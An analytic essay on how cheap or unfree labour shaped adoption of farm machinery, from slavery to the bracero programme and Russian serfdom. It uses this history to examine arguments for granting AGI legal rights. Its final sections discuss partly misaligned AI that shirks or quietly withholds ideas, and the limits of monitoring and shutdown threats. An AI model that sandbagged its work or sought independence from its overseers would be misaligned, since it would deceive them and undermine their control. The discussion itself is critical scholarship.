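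Wheat ripens all at once and a blade can cut the whole stalk, which made the reaper much easier to build than a mechanical cotton picker. Northern farmers also had few workers available at harvest, when they needed them most. By about 1860 the reaper let a worker harvest 50 to 100% more wheat than with a cradle, a scythe fitted with a frame to catch the grain. Olmstead and Rhode think the Mexican cottons probably increased the amount of cotton a worker could pick by more than that. Northern and Southern farmers were both trying to relieve a shortage of workers at harvest, and they found different solutions at least partly because they grew different crops.

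Planters did buy some kinds of machinery. In the 1840s many bought scrapers that let a worker weed about two-thirds more land in a day than with a hoe, and by the 1850s machine seeders were common. These purchases make sense under the break-even rule, since enslaved workers were expensive and planters could use the hours a scraper saved to grow more cotton.

Cotton also kept workers out of factories. Early manufacturers in the Northeast relied on women and children, whose labour was worth little on a grain farm. Olmstead and Rhode (2020), discussing work by Claudia Goldin and Kenneth Sokoloff, explain that women picked cotton nearly as well as men, so a Southern factory had to compete with the plantation for their labour. A technology that made labour more valuable in one industry may thus have slowed mechanisation in another.

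### Technology that sustained slavery

Most of this debate is about how slavery affected technology. *Technological Change, Slavery, and the Slave Trade*, Gemery and Hogendorn's chapter in a volume edited by the historian Michael Adas, instead asks how far new technology helped slavery to arise and last. It examines sugar growing in the West Indies and the slave trade that supplied it. It finds that the sugar planters invented and adopted little new technology, while the people who captured, sold and shipped slaves made many innovations.

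The cotton gin made upland cotton profitable to process, and new seed multiplied what each enslaved person could harvest. Both raised the value of slaves and encouraged planters to take slavery west, but neither made slavery necessary. Behavioral Scientist's *Slavery and Economic Growth in the Early United States* argues that cotton, unlike sugar, had no intrinsic technological link to slavery. If the country had abolished slavery in 1790, free families might have settled the cotton region, as they settled Ohio and Illinois.

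Owners of labour can thus invest in obtaining it, controlling it and making it more productive, as well as replacing it. Companies that own AI systems can do the same, and some of the tools they buy to control their agents may also make those agents safer.

### Planters' profits and the cost of slavery

A planter compared the value of the cotton with his own labour costs and ignored the costs to the people he enslaved. In *One Giant Leap*, Hornbeck and Logan (2025) try to estimate the costs to enslaved people. They use *r* for the planter's yearly cost for one enslaved person, including the income he gave up by not selling that person, and *c* for the cost to the enslaved person.

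Suppose one enslaved person becomes free and moves to a free farm that pays a wage of *w*. A profit-seeking planter buys labour until the last worker's output is worth just *r*, and the free farm hires until it is worth just *w*, so the move changes output by *w* − *r*. It also changes the true cost of labour by *w* − *c*, because a free worker accepts a job only if the wage covers the cost of doing it. The net gain is the change in output minus the change in cost, or *c* − *r*.

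An earlier draft, Hornbeck and Logan (2023), sets *r* at $60 a year in 1860, averaged over adults and children. Since *c* is much harder to measure, the draft considers three approaches. The first uses the extra pay that landowners offered freed people to go on working in gangs, about two and a half times ordinary farm income. The second adds pay for every hour of the year, since enslaved people controlled none of their time. The third starts from how much extra pay people demand for a more dangerous job, which implies that they value their lives at about 150 times their yearly income. With a free income of $40, that comes to $6,000, or $420 a year at 7% interest. Multiplying each gap by four million people gives these totals:

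| How to value the cost of slavery | *c* per year | *c* − *r* | Total gain as a share of US output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium for gang work | $100 | $40 | 4% |
| Premium plus pay for all hours | $180 | $120 | 12% |
| Value of a life | $420 | $360 | 35% |

The first and last rows match the range of 4 to 35% in the 2025 version. The range is wide because the estimate depends heavily on the choice of *c*, and Hornbeck and Logan acknowledge that the value of a life could overstate or understate the cost of slavery. Even the lowest gain equals about seven years of technical progress at the time.

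None of this gain would have appeared in a planter's accounts or in national income. Several studies cited by Chicago Booth estimate that Southern farm output fell by a third between 1860 and 1880. Slavery could be profitable for owners even when its total costs exceeded the value of what it produced. Hornbeck and Logan add that a new technology can make such a loss worse. The cotton gin raised output but also led planters to use more slave labour, and each additional person forced into that work bore costs greater than the value of the cotton they produced.

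### Whether slavery held back Southern growth

Researchers also disagree about whether slavery held back ordinary economic growth. Allen and colleagues use a model of the 1860 economy to estimate what would happen if slavery ended and people could choose their own work. In their model, farming shrinks, manufacturing and services expand, and GDP rises by 9.1%. Hornbeck and Logan expect output to fall. The results differ largely because Allen and colleagues' model lets freed people leave farming and move north. Most freed people stayed in the South for decades, so the 9.1% is better read as an estimate of what free movement could have achieved than of what happened after the war.

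Slavery may also have weakened investment in shared infrastructure and schools. The Behavioral Scientist article argues that landowners in the free states pushed for canals, railways and schools because these attracted settlers and raised the price of land. Planters already had a captive workforce whose value did not depend on local development. Conversable Economist's *How Slavery Held Back Growth* (2026) reviews similar research on why free workers avoided the slave states, and quotes Abraham Lincoln's 1854 remark that these were "places for poor white people to remove FROM".

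On the other side, Stelzner and Beckert (2024), in *The contribution of enslaved workers to output and growth*, use slave prices to estimate how much enslaved people added to regional and national output. An Equitable Growth column on an earlier version of their work reports that, from 1839 to 1859, rising output per enslaved worker drove growth per head across much of the South, while output per head fell among free Southerners who owned no slaves. By these figures, enslaved people produced much of the South's growth, but the dispute is over whether the South grew faster than it would have with free workers, which the figures do not establish.

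### Patents after Reconstruction

After the war, the federal government kept troops in the South and supervised labour contracts between freed people and landowners. This period, called Reconstruction, ended in 1877. Southern states then brought back laws that restricted where Black people could work. Vagrancy laws made unemployment a crime, and anti-enticement laws barred employers from offering better terms to someone already under contract.

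Jung and Yoon (2025), in *The shadow of slavery on industrial innovation*, find that manufacturing patents fell behind in the counties where slavery had been most common. Their 2022 draft of the paper follows 921 Southern counties from 1850 to 1900. It compares changes in patents per head between counties in the same state that had different shares of their population enslaved in 1860. Other local conditions might have affected both that share and invention, so Jung and Yoon repeat the analysis using only the part of the share predicted by how well the climate suited cotton, tobacco, rice and sugar. In counties outside the South, a climate suited to these crops had no such link with patents.

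The table shows the draft's estimates converted into the approximate change in patents after Reconstruction for each additional ten percentage points of the population enslaved in 1860.

| Type of patent | Simple comparison | Using crop climate |
|---|---|---|
| All | −1% | −2% |
| Manufacturing | −8% | −20% |
| Manufacturing, low-skill industries | −7% | −15% |
| Manufacturing, high-skill industries | −2% (not significant) | −5% (not significant) |
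| Farming | −1% | +1% (not significant) |

The two methods give estimates for manufacturing that point in the same direction but differ in size. There was no clear gap in patents before the war. Between 1851 and 1860, counties with many slaves averaged 1.7 patents and those with few averaged 1.5. No gap opened between 1860 and 1880 either. But if slavery discouraged invention across the whole South, through the region's schools for example, comparing Southern counties with one another would not reveal it.

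Jung and Yoon apply the Habakkuk hypothesis to the new laws. They argue that former slaveholding counties enforced the laws more strictly, which kept Black workers available as cheap unskilled labour and gave manufacturers there less reason to invent ways of saving labour. The timing also fits, because employers after Reconstruction could bind workers but not sell them, which made a labour-saving machine harder to justify than under slavery. But the data come at ten-year intervals, so the timing is only approximate. Other changes could also have contributed if they affected these counties differently in the 1880s, including the spread of cotton mills.

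As a further test, Jung and Yoon measure how much being able to read improved a factory worker's chance of a skilled job. Until 1880 the benefit was about the same in counties where slavery had been common as in those where it had been rare. The benefit then fell in the former slaveholding counties, mainly in low-skill industries, as one would expect if manufacturers there had turned to methods that needed less skill. The test covers only white workers, because factories gave nearly all Black workers unskilled jobs whether or not they could read, so it is indirect evidence for an explanation that starts with restrictions on Black workers.

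Farm patents show no comparable fall. Jung and Yoon suggest that the new laws restored familiar conditions in Southern farming, which had always relied on forced labour, but gave manufacturers a large supply of cheap, restricted labour for the first time.

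## Two sudden losses of cheap farm labour: the 1927 flood and the end of the bracero programme

Law and violence still made it hard for Black families to leave Southern cotton farms in the 1920s, sixty years after slavery ended. In 1927 a flood weakened the planters' hold over their workers in some counties but not in others nearby. In 1964 the federal government ended a programme that had supplied American farms with Mexican guest workers, known as braceros. Economists have compared the places and crops that lost cheap labour with similar ones that did not.

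### How planters kept their workers

Planters in the Mississippi Delta, a cotton region beside the river, depended on Black wage workers and sharecroppers, who farmed a plot in return for part of the crop. Hornbeck and Naidu (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, explain that planters could use the South's anti-enticement and vagrancy laws to keep these workers, though historians disagree about how well the laws worked. Planters also offered protection from white violence, which was valuable to people with few enforceable rights. LeRoy Percy, a leading Delta planter, resisted the Ku Klux Klan to protect his Black workers.

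Hornbeck and Naidu write the wage a planter had to pay as *w* − *a* − *m*, where *w* is what a Black worker could earn elsewhere, *a* is the yearly value of the planter's protection, and *m* is the cost of moving, spread over the years. With invented figures, a worker who could earn $500 a year in Chicago, valued protection at $60 a year and faced moving costs of $140 a year would stay for $300. If the protection became worthless and moving costs halved, the planter would have to pay $430.

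By the break-even rule, low wages make machines harder to justify. Southern farmers hardly used tractors, even though models that could prepare and cultivate cotton land were on sale well before the 1930s. Replacing mules and horses with tractors reduced the labour needed by about 30%.

The economic historian Warren Whatley, quoted by Hornbeck and Naidu, argued that planters were slow to adopt tractors partly because of low pay and partly because of "the form of that cheap labor", meaning contracts that lasted a full year. As before the Civil War, picking needed the most people, so planters signed up families for the year to be sure of having enough in the autumn. A tractor saved work earlier in the season, when the planter was already committed to those families. Suppose a planter pays ten families $300 each a year. A tractor that does the spring work of three families saves almost none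 of their $900 if the planter still needs all ten at harvest. A planter in this position might refuse a tractor even after wages rose.

### The flood

In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. The Red Cross set up refugee camps, which took in 45% of the Black population of the flooded areas in Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas. Local planters in effect controlled the camps and forced Black men to work on the levees or on planters' farms. Guards beat people who tried to leave. In one camp, run by Percy's son Will, Black refugees had to work unpaid and wear a labourer's tag to get food. A Red Cross memo told plantation owners how to apply for "their labor to be returned". The Delta & Pine Land Company, one of the country's largest cotton plantations, opened its own camp and had its workers taken there by special train.

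Many families left anyway, some of them probably because of the abuse. Planters had lost their credibility as protectors, which lowered *a*. The flood had already uprooted people and left less cotton to pick, which lowered *m*. *The Chicago Defender*, a Black newspaper, reported on the camps and listed jobs in Northern cities. Percy thought the planters' most serious problem was "the loss of labor, which is great and is continuing".

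Planters soon took an interest in machines. In November 1927 the *Engineering News Record* reported that at least two-thirds of families had left some districts where farmers could not grow a crop that year, and that farm-machinery salesmen were busy there. In 1931 Mississippi's agricultural extension service compared five Delta plantations worked by tenants with five worked by tractor.

### Flooded and unflooded counties

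Hornbeck and Naidu followed 163 cotton counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee from 1900 to 1970. They compared counties in the same state that had been similar before 1927 but differed in how much of their land flooded. From 1920 to 1930, the Black share of the population fell by 14% in flooded counties relative to the others. From the average share of 46%, that would be a fall to about 40%.

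The total population hardly changed, because white people moved in. The supply of cheap workers available to planters therefore fell more than the total supply of workers. No county wage records exist to confirm that labour became more expensive, but the value of crops per resident later rose in the flooded counties, which is consistent with higher wages.

The table shows the estimates converted to percentages. Each compares the change since 1925 in a fully flooded county with the change in an unflooded one, adjusting for distance from the river, terrain, location and suitability for cotton and corn.

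| Difference in flooded counties | 1930 | 1940 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of farm machinery | −7% (not significant) | +46% | +124% |
| Number of tractors | +60% | +159% | +58% |
| Average farm size | +4% (not significant) | +20% | +106% |
| Land value per acre of farmland | −4% (not significant) | −10% | −26% |

The tractor figures start near zero. The difference is about four extra tractors per hundred farms in 1940 and about 62 in 1970.

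The gap in machinery between the flooded counties and the others widened for decades, which helps to rule out the explanation that farmers simply replaced flood-damaged equipment with newer models. If that were the reason, the flooded counties would have moved ahead at once and the others would have caught up as their own equipment wore out. The flood also did not noticeably improve the soil, since cotton and corn yields per acre changed little. The flood's effect on the later figures is less certain, because the mechanical cotton picker, the Second World War and the civil rights movement also changed Southern farming and may have affected these counties differently.

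Hornbeck and Naidu tested whether counties beside a large river might have modernised even without a flood. They compared 171 counties within 50 km of a major river with 72 counties 50 to 150 km away, all in Southern states that the 1927 flood had not reached. Before 1927 the riverside counties had resembled the flooded ones, with larger Black populations and more small farms than the more distant counties. After 1927 they did not lose Black residents or gain machinery relative to the more distant counties, and if anything they invested slightly less.

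These results concern adoption, since manufacturers had already designed the tractors. Hornbeck and Naidu think the flood was probably too small to encourage new labour-saving inventions. Not every employer adopted the machines quickly. The Delta & Pine Land Company tried tractors in the early 1930s but did not switch to them until the Second World War, because it feared public disapproval of the unemployment they would cause.

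### The end of the bracero programme

Under the bracero programme, a series of agreements between the United States and Mexico, American farms could hire Mexican workers from 1942 to 1964, usually for six weeks to six months at a time. At its height it supplied almost half a million workers a year. *Mechanization and Mexican Labor in California Agriculture* (Runsten and LeVeen, 1981) describes the braceros as young men who were paid by the amount they picked and could be sent home at a grower's request for working too slowly. President Kennedy argued that the programme held down the pay of American farm workers. In 1962 the US government raised the wage that farmers had to offer braceros, and at the end of 1964 it closed the programme.

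In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017) tested whether American workers benefited from the end of the bracero programme. They searched government archives for bracero numbers by state. In 1955 braceros made up more than 20% of seasonal farm workers in six states and a smaller share in 17, while 23 states had none. If farmers had kept the same crops, methods and equipment, wages in a state where braceros were 30% of the workforce should have risen by about 12%. If farmers had been able to change only the amount of equipment, wages should have risen by about 3%.

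Third, farmers may switch methods without wages rising at all. In an invented example, 40 workers farm 100 acres. Hand methods need one worker for every two acres, and machine methods need one for every ten. All 40 have work when 75 acres are farmed by hand and 25 by machine. If 12 workers leave, farmers can keep all the land in use by farming 45 acres by hand and 55 by machine. Each method still uses the same number of workers per acre, so an extra worker is worth no more than before, and farmers have no reason to raise wages.

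The results fit this third possibility. According to *The Effects of Excluding Low-Skill Foreign Workers*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, farm wages rose by about 14% from 1964 to 1969 in both groups of states that had used braceros, and by about 21% in the states that had not. Clemens and colleagues statistically rejected both predicted wage increases and found no sign that farms hired more American seasonal workers. There is also little sign that unauthorised migrants, who might not have appeared in the figures, took the braceros' place. Officials recorded more than 99.5% of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 as returning to Mexico, and border arrests did not rise much in the next few years.

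Farmers adjusted differently depending on the crop. Machines were available for harvesting tomatoes and cotton, and output of these crops dipped only briefly in the states that had relied on braceros. Clemens and colleagues also examined six crops with no comparable machine: asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery, cucumbers and citrus. Output of five of the six fell sharply and stayed low. Conversely, the Wilson Center notes that an earlier group of braceros, recruited during the First World War, encouraged farmers to plant more sugar beets.

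Runsten and LeVeen found that California growers responded in several ways that required no new machines. Strawberry growers turned to sharecropping, while lettuce and lemon growers reorganised the work. White asparagus, a labour-intensive crop, almost disappeared from the state. In 1964 the United States supplied 76% of West Germany's canned asparagus imports and Taiwan 1%. By 1971 Taiwan supplied 95%. Taiwan had begun building its export industry before the bracero programme ended, so the loss of braceros was not the only cause. Still, employers who lose cheap labour at home may look for it abroad instead of buying machines.

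### The tomato harvester

The clearest case of machines replacing braceros is the harvest of tomatoes grown for canning. In the last years of the programme, braceros made up 80 to 90% of the workers at the peak of California's harvest, even though the machine that later replaced them was already on sale.

According to Runsten and LeVeen, labour shortages during the Second World War led engineers at the University of California to look for ways to harvest tomatoes by machine. Jack Hanna, a plant breeder there, worked on a tomato that was tough enough for a machine to handle and ripened all at once. By 1949 he and the engineers had a design for a harvester, but the plant still needed years of work. Growers took little interest in the 1950s, when braceros provided steady labour at an almost constant wage. Their association's support included a $1,000 grant in 1956. When Congress began to discuss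 ending the bracero programme in 1959, the association paid for a "crash program", and the engineers had a prototype in the field the same year.

Few growers bought the harvester until the braceros left. The table shows how quickly they adopted it afterwards, along with wage indexes for the tomato harvest and for American farms in general.

| Year | Share of California's canning tomatoes picked by machine | Tomato harvest wage (1960 = 100) | US farm wage (1960 = 100) |
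|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 3.5% | 104 | 113 |
| 1965 | 20% | 131 | 118 |
| 1966 | 70% | 138 | 126 |
| 1967 | 80% | 135 | 139 |
| 1970 | 100% | 169 | 179 |

Tomato wages help to explain why Clemens and colleagues found no lasting rise in pay. They jumped by 26% in 1965, but by 1967, after most growers had switched to machines, they had again fallen behind farm wages nationally. Women who sorted tomatoes on the moving harvester replaced most of the male pickers and earned less. Between 1964 and 1970 the labour needed to harvest a ton of tomatoes fell by almost two-thirds.

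Adoption depended on canners as well as wages. Canners bought nearly all the tomatoes under contracts that specified the seed, so a grower could not switch to the new variety without their consent. Machine-picked tomatoes arrived in bulk containers and needed more washing and sorting, so canners had to change their canneries. Many held back while braceros were available. Once canners accepted the new tomatoes, growers could save $5.41 to $7.47 a ton, when a ton sold for about $35.

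Clemens and colleagues compare California with Ohio, where there were almost no braceros and growers did not mechanise as quickly after 1964. But Runsten and LeVeen point out that Ohio's farms were smaller, its weather and tomato varieties were different, and its canners made juice and soup instead of paste and ketchup. Ohio's growers might therefore have kept picking by hand even if they had lost a large bracero workforce. The timing in California is better evidence, because adoption there rose from 3.5% to 70% within two years of the programme's end.

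Cheap labour delayed the harvester's adoption and probably slowed its development, but did not stop its invention. The university kept the project going through a decade in which growers saw little use for it. Without that work, growers would have had no machine to buy in 1965. Opponents of the project's public funding sued the university in 1979, according to Choices' *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce*.

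Further labour conflict led growers to adopt a second machine, the electronic sorter. They began to buy sorters after strikes in 1974 and a 1975 California law that gave farm workers the right to form unions. The sorters removed about half the remaining jobs on the harvester, and by 1981 growers used them for nearly all of the state's canning tomatoes.

### Patents after 1964

San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, tested whether the end of the programme also encouraged invention. The study covers 16 crops and about 2,500 American patents for harvesting and mowing from 1948 to 1985. San used a computer search to match each patent to the first crop named in its text, and compared crops by the share of their seasonal labour done by foreign workers, nearly all of them Mexican, in 1964. That share ranged from 2% for tobacco to 55% for lettuce.

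After 1964, each additional percentage point of foreign labour was associated with 3.3% more patents. A difference of 16 points, one standard deviation, corresponded to about 71% more patents, or nearly three extra a year for a typical crop. The effect was 2.3% per point when San gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited. The gap appeared soon after the programme ended, peaked within three or four years and lasted at least 15 years. The quick start suggests that some inventions were already close to completion, as the tomato harvester had been, but inventors also seem to have developed new ones, since the gap lasted so long.

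Growers may have used more braceros on crops that were due for mechanisation anyway. San addressed this by using only the part of each crop's foreign share predicted by how close its growing areas were to Mexico and how many people of Mexican origin lived there in 1940. This gave a larger estimate, 4.5% per point.

Individual crops did not always follow the average. The table gives patents per year, calculated from San's totals.

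| Crop | Foreign share of seasonal labour, 1964 | Patents a year, 1948–1964 | Patents a year, 1965–1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lettuce | 55% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Sugarcane | 47% | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Tomatoes | 26% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Cotton | 4% | 29.1 | 13.2 |
| Grapes | 3% | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Lettuce depended most on foreign workers but gained few patents. Grapes used hardly any foreign workers and had the largest proportional increase in patents. Runsten and LeVeen's explanation for grapes still involves scarce labour. Cotton pickers used to arrive in California's Central Valley two or three weeks early to pick grapes. When machines took over the cotton harvest, fewer pickers came, and work began on a grape harvester. A crop can thus lose workers because of a machine built for another crop, and San's measure does not capture such losses.

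Cotton patents fell, perhaps because growers already had a mechanical picker. Cotton used few braceros by 1964, so its fall widens the gap in patenting between crops with many braceros and crops with few. When San added ten large field crops, including wheat and corn, and assumed they also used little foreign labour, the estimate fell only to 2.8% per point.

If scarce labour encourages labour-saving technology in particular, the effect should be strongest for tasks that need the most workers. Harvesting took about half of all labour on the average crop, cultivating about a quarter and soil preparation about 15%. For each point of foreign labour, patents rose by an estimated 3.1% for harvesting and 0.9% for cultivating, and fell by 0.5% for soil preparation. Only the harvesting estimate was statistically significant. Acemoglu's theorem predicts this pattern, but San used the type of task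 to infer which patents saved labour, not what each invention did.

### Why landowners resisted

Landowners fought both changes even though they then bought machines. The break-even rule explains why. The threshing machine in the earlier example costs $1,000 a year and does the work of five labourers. If the wage doubles from $150 to $300, the farmer buys the machine and pays $1,000 instead of $1,500, but that is still $250 more than the labourers cost before the wage rose.

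Landowners could still have gained if they had been buying too little machinery before the flood, as Acemoglu's model allows when firms learn from one another for free. Hornbeck and Naidu reason that land prices would have jumped soon after the flood if buyers had expected such gains, but prices did not jump. Some estimates do show land values per acre of total county area rising later, but by then farmers had paid to clear and plough more land. The Delta & Pine Land Company's profits did not increase either.

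The end of the bracero programme also hurt landowners. San found that, within states that had used braceros, farm values fell in counties that grew more of the affected crops relative to other counties, and had not recovered by 1982. Politicians from these states had seen little reason to end the programme. Clemens and colleagues found that support in congressional votes dropped sharply in 1963 only among representatives of states that did not rely on braceros. This makes it unlikely that the programme ended because new machines had made the workers unnecessary.

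Machines also brought California's growers large fixed costs and made them more dependent on the canners. But landowners' losses do not show that society lost overall, because Black families gained the chance to leave for better work, and new harvesting machines may have made food cheaper or helped other inventors. Neither study measured those benefits.

### From farm workers to other kinds of labour

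Neither group of workers was enslaved. Many Black families left the Delta despite planters' efforts to keep them, and braceros came for a limited time under contract. Employers could not sell workers in either group, so the results apply more directly to workers whose pay is low because they have few alternatives than to slaves who were sold for high prices.

The effects on a few counties or crops may also differ from those on a whole economy. A flooded county could buy tractors without affecting their price and sell cotton on a world market. If every cotton county had lost its workers at once, the prices of tractors and cotton would probably have risen, and inventors would have had a larger market. Hornbeck and Naidu found little change in counties bordering the flooded area compared with those further away. Local spillovers therefore seem to have been small, but that does not show what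 a nationwide shortage would do. The loss of the braceros was larger, about 11% of the country's seasonal farm workforce in 1964, but still within one industry. San adds that farming may be more open to labour-saving inventions than other industries.

Both events removed labour, whereas AI adds it, and adding labour may not simply reverse the effects of removing it, because farmers still know how to build a harvester when workers become plentiful again. San could not study the arrival of the braceros in 1942 because records by crop did not go back that far. Runsten and LeVeen do report one case in which workers returned. In the 1960s, unauthorised migrants slowed the adoption of new machines and weedkillers for sugar beets, and in 1976 workers still did 40% of the thinning and 90% of the hoeing by hand.

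San applies the result to AI, arguing that if AI replaces some workers, they become available for other jobs and wages fall, which gives companies less reason to automate those jobs. In this argument, cheap human labour slows the spread of AI. The farm studies do not test whether cheap AI labour would slow the development of other kinds of AI.

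## The argument that unfree AI labour would hold back growth and innovation

The farm studies are about employers who buy fewer machines because they have cheap workers. In *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, published by the Windfall Trust, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein focus more on the workers. They argue that AI systems that own nothing and cannot refuse work will make little effort and invent little, so an economy that relied on them would grow more slowly than one in which AI systems were legally free.

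Salib and Goldstein's argument is about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), by which they mean systems with human-level intelligence, a human-level ability to plan and pursue goals, and partial misalignment. A partly misaligned system sometimes pursues goals that people do not want. They expect AGI to be misaligned because nobody yet knows how to prevent it. Much of their case depends on this misalignment, since a system whose only goals were its owner's would work hard without pay.

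### Four costs of owning workers

The first problem is lost effort. Workers who keep the proceeds of extra work have a reason to do it. Owned workers lack that reason because the owner takes whatever they produce. Salib and Goldstein expect an AGI to work well if paid and to shirk if unpaid, provided that money would help it pursue its own goals.

Owned workers also have little reason to innovate, because their discoveries belong to someone else. Salib and Goldstein consider this especially harmful because economic models predict explosive growth if AI systems do research, particularly on AI itself, and only modest growth if they do not. But a company that owns an AGI would also own its discoveries, so it has a strong reason to order research. Innovation suffers only if the AGI can do that research badly or withhold ideas without the company noticing.

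Salib and Goldstein add that owners may oppose inventions that make their workers less valuable, as they say Southern slaveholders did. Cotton planters are a weak example because there was no working cotton-picking machine for them to oppose.

A third problem is that owned workers may end up in the wrong jobs. Free workers tend to move to better-paid work, which is usually more valuable to others. An owner may forbid such a move, and Salib and Goldstein doubt that OpenAI would let its best models do research for its competitor Anthropic. They also fear that "AGI Einsteins" will answer customer queries because there is no wage to show what else they could do. Copying makes this second worry less serious, because a company can run the same model as a researcher and as a chatbot at once. The company has to ration computing power instead, which has a market price. Copying does not resolve the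 first worry, since the company can still withhold every copy from a rival.

The fourth drawback is weak legal accountability. An owned AGI cannot sign a binding contract or pay damages, so the law can influence it only through a person, who may not know what the AGI is doing. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) compares this to a law that could punish Walmart for a murder by an employee, but not the employee. The employee, who knows about the plan and could easily stop it, would have no legal reason to do so.

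### Force or rights

Owners have traditionally dealt with shirking by watching workers and punishing them. Salib and Goldstein give four reasons why this would not work well for AGI:

- Surveillance and punishment would be harder and more expensive than with humans.
- The companies doing it would have incentives that lead them away from the best policy.
- No owner could gather all the scattered information needed to put each system in the right job.
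- Without rights, threats would be neither proportionate nor credible.

Salib and Goldstein's longer article on conflict between humans and AI, *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), helps explain the last reason. A company whose system shares 40% of its goals would rather have one that shares 80%. A misaligned AGI therefore already expects its owner to shut it down or retrain it, so threatening to do so adds little.

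The first reason is the most doubtful. A company can record everything a model writes, run it many times on the same task and compare the results, which a landlord could not do with a serf. These methods help only if someone can tell good work from bad. A computer can check some mathematical proofs within minutes, but it may take years to learn whether a research proposal was the best the model could have written.

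Salib and Goldstein would instead give AGI three kinds of rights. Property rights would let it keep some of the wealth it creates, and contract rights would let it make and enforce binding agreements. Basic tort rights would protect it from threats and extortion by letting it sue for harm. Corporations already have such rights without being conscious. Together, the three rights would give AGI nearly full legal independence.

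Arbel and colleagues later made a more limited proposal for an "algorithmic corporation" that AI systems would run but humans would own. It could hold property, sign contracts and pay damages, so its AI managers would have a reason to obey the law. How hard they worked might depend on how much of the profit the owners could take out, which was also an important question on Russian estates.

### The abolition of Russian serfdom

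Salib and Goldstein's most detailed historical evidence comes from Russia, which freed its serfs in 1861. Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2017), in a draft of *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom*, studied 46 provinces of European Russia. In 1858, serfs made up 45% of the rural population in the average province, but the share ranged from 0.1% in Arkhangelsk to 83% in Mogilev. Most other peasants lived on state land or were free farm workers, with fixed taxes and rents. If serfdom held farming back, harvests after 1861 should have improved most in the provinces where serfs had been most common.

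The study measures farm productivity as grain harvested per unit of grain sown. It compares the change in each province with that province's earlier trend. Provinces with many serfs were not improving faster than others before 1861.

Other changes around 1861 could still have affected these provinces differently. To address this, Markevich and Zhuravskaya used Catherine the Great's takeover of the monasteries' lands and serfs in 1764. The state was less likely to give these lands to nobles than its other lands, so provinces that had once had many monastery serfs had fewer privately owned serfs in 1858. They repeated the analysis using only the part of the serf share that this history predicts.

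The abolition of serfdom raised grain productivity in an average province by an estimated 16.5%, about as much as 39 years of ordinary progress. The reform had two stages. Emancipation gave serfs personal freedom at once, while land reform, which took until 1882, transferred land to peasant communes in return for long-term payments. Emancipation raised productivity by an estimated 35.3%, and land reform lowered it by an estimated 15.4%. These two estimates come from a separate calculation, so they do not add up exactly to 16.5%.

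Many communes periodically redistributed land among households, which gave a family little reason to improve a plot it might lose. Land reform was associated with lower productivity only where such communes were common. This finding complicates a simple contrast between free and unfree labour, because these peasants were legally free but could not count on keeping the benefit of their work.

### Keeping the extra harvest

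Emancipation improved harvests quickly, and Markevich and Zhuravskaya think the main reason was the end of the *ratchet effect*. For example, a household might harvest 100 sacks of grain and owe its lord 40. If it works harder and harvests 120, the lord raises the dues to 60. The household still keeps 60 sacks, so it learns not to work harder. Emancipation fixed the dues by law, so former serfs kept any increase.

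Some landlords had already kept dues steady under serfdom. Markevich and Zhuravskaya could not observe these arrangements directly, so their proxy was the share of serfs who later agreed terms with their landlord without officials imposing them. Abolition significantly raised productivity in the 25 provinces where that share was below about half, but not in the others. Former serfs also began to choose which grains to sow with more regard to weather and prices, another sign that they were taking more care.

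This supports Salib and Goldstein's claim about effort but weakens the case that effort requires full legal independence. A serf whose lord reliably didn't raise the dues seems to have had much of the same incentive as a free peasant. An AI company could let a system earn computing time for its own projects and promise never to raise its workload in response. But the promise would be hard to believe, since the company could retrain the system at any time.

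The ratchet effect also depends on how well an owner can observe the work. Output per person in the American South fell after abolition, partly because freed people worked fewer hours. Overseers there could weigh each basket of cotton, but Russian landlords could not easily see whether a serf had ploughed carefully. The Russian case is therefore a better guide to AI work that is hard to check than to work that a computer can test.

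### Factory output and technical change

Salib and Goldstein report that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's industrial output by 39 to 86%. In the 2017 draft, these figures measure different effects. The 39% is the effect in an average province, estimated by the simple comparison. The 86% is the effect of a serf share 24 percentage points higher, estimated by the method based on monastery lands. The table shows both quantities under both methods.

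| Estimated rise in industrial output | Simple comparison | Using monastery lands |
|---|---|---|
| In an average province | 39% | About 220% |
| For a serf share 24 points higher | 19% | 86% |

The two methods give such different estimates that the size of the effect is very uncertain. Markevich and Zhuravskaya suggest that the second method mainly captures provinces where nobles badly wanted land and so bound many peasants as serfs. Their estimates also changed over time. In an earlier VoxEU column, *Serfdom and Russian Economic Development*, they put the rise in industrial output at 60% and calculated that Russia would have been about twice as rich by 1913 if it had freed the serfs in 1820. The 2017 draft reduced the estimate of Russia's wealth to about 50% richer. The published article, Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2018), describes a significant but partial catch-up by the provinces where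 most people had been serfs.

None of these results measures invention. Peasants can get more grain from the same seed by sowing at the right time and weeding carefully. Markevich and Zhuravskaya cite a consensus among historians that Russian farm tools and machines did not improve until the end of the nineteenth century. Farmers also needed about as many days to cultivate a given area in the 1890s as in the 1850s. The industrial gains probably came from people moving from villages to factories. The study therefore supports the claims about effort and allocation, but it does not test whether free workers innovate more.

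Salib and Goldstein's other examples come from communist economies. They cite the economist János Kornai for a finding that energy workers in East Germany were less than half as productive as those in West Germany. But East Germany also had different investment, equipment and prices, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of unfree labour. Salib and Goldstein also report that private plots covered about 3% of the Soviet Union's sown land but produced 40 to 60% of its food. If the figure was 50%, each acre of private land produced about 32 times as much as other land. Effort alone is unlikely to explain such a gap, because families probably spent far more hours on each private acre and may have produced more valuable food on it.

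### How long humans would wait to gain

Salib and Goldstein accept that AI systems with rights would take some of the economy's output. They argue that even if AI systems consumed half of it, humans would gain once faster growth had made the economy more than twice as large as it would have been with unfree AI labour.

How long this takes depends on the difference in growth. In the table, output grows by 3% a year with owned AI systems and faster with free ones, which take half of output from the start. The middle column shows when annual human income catches up. The last column shows when humans have also made up the income lost in the meantime, ignoring interest.

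| Extra growth with free AI systems | Years until yearly human income catches up | Years until humans recover the earlier losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 72 | 98 |
| 2 percentage points | 36 | 55 |
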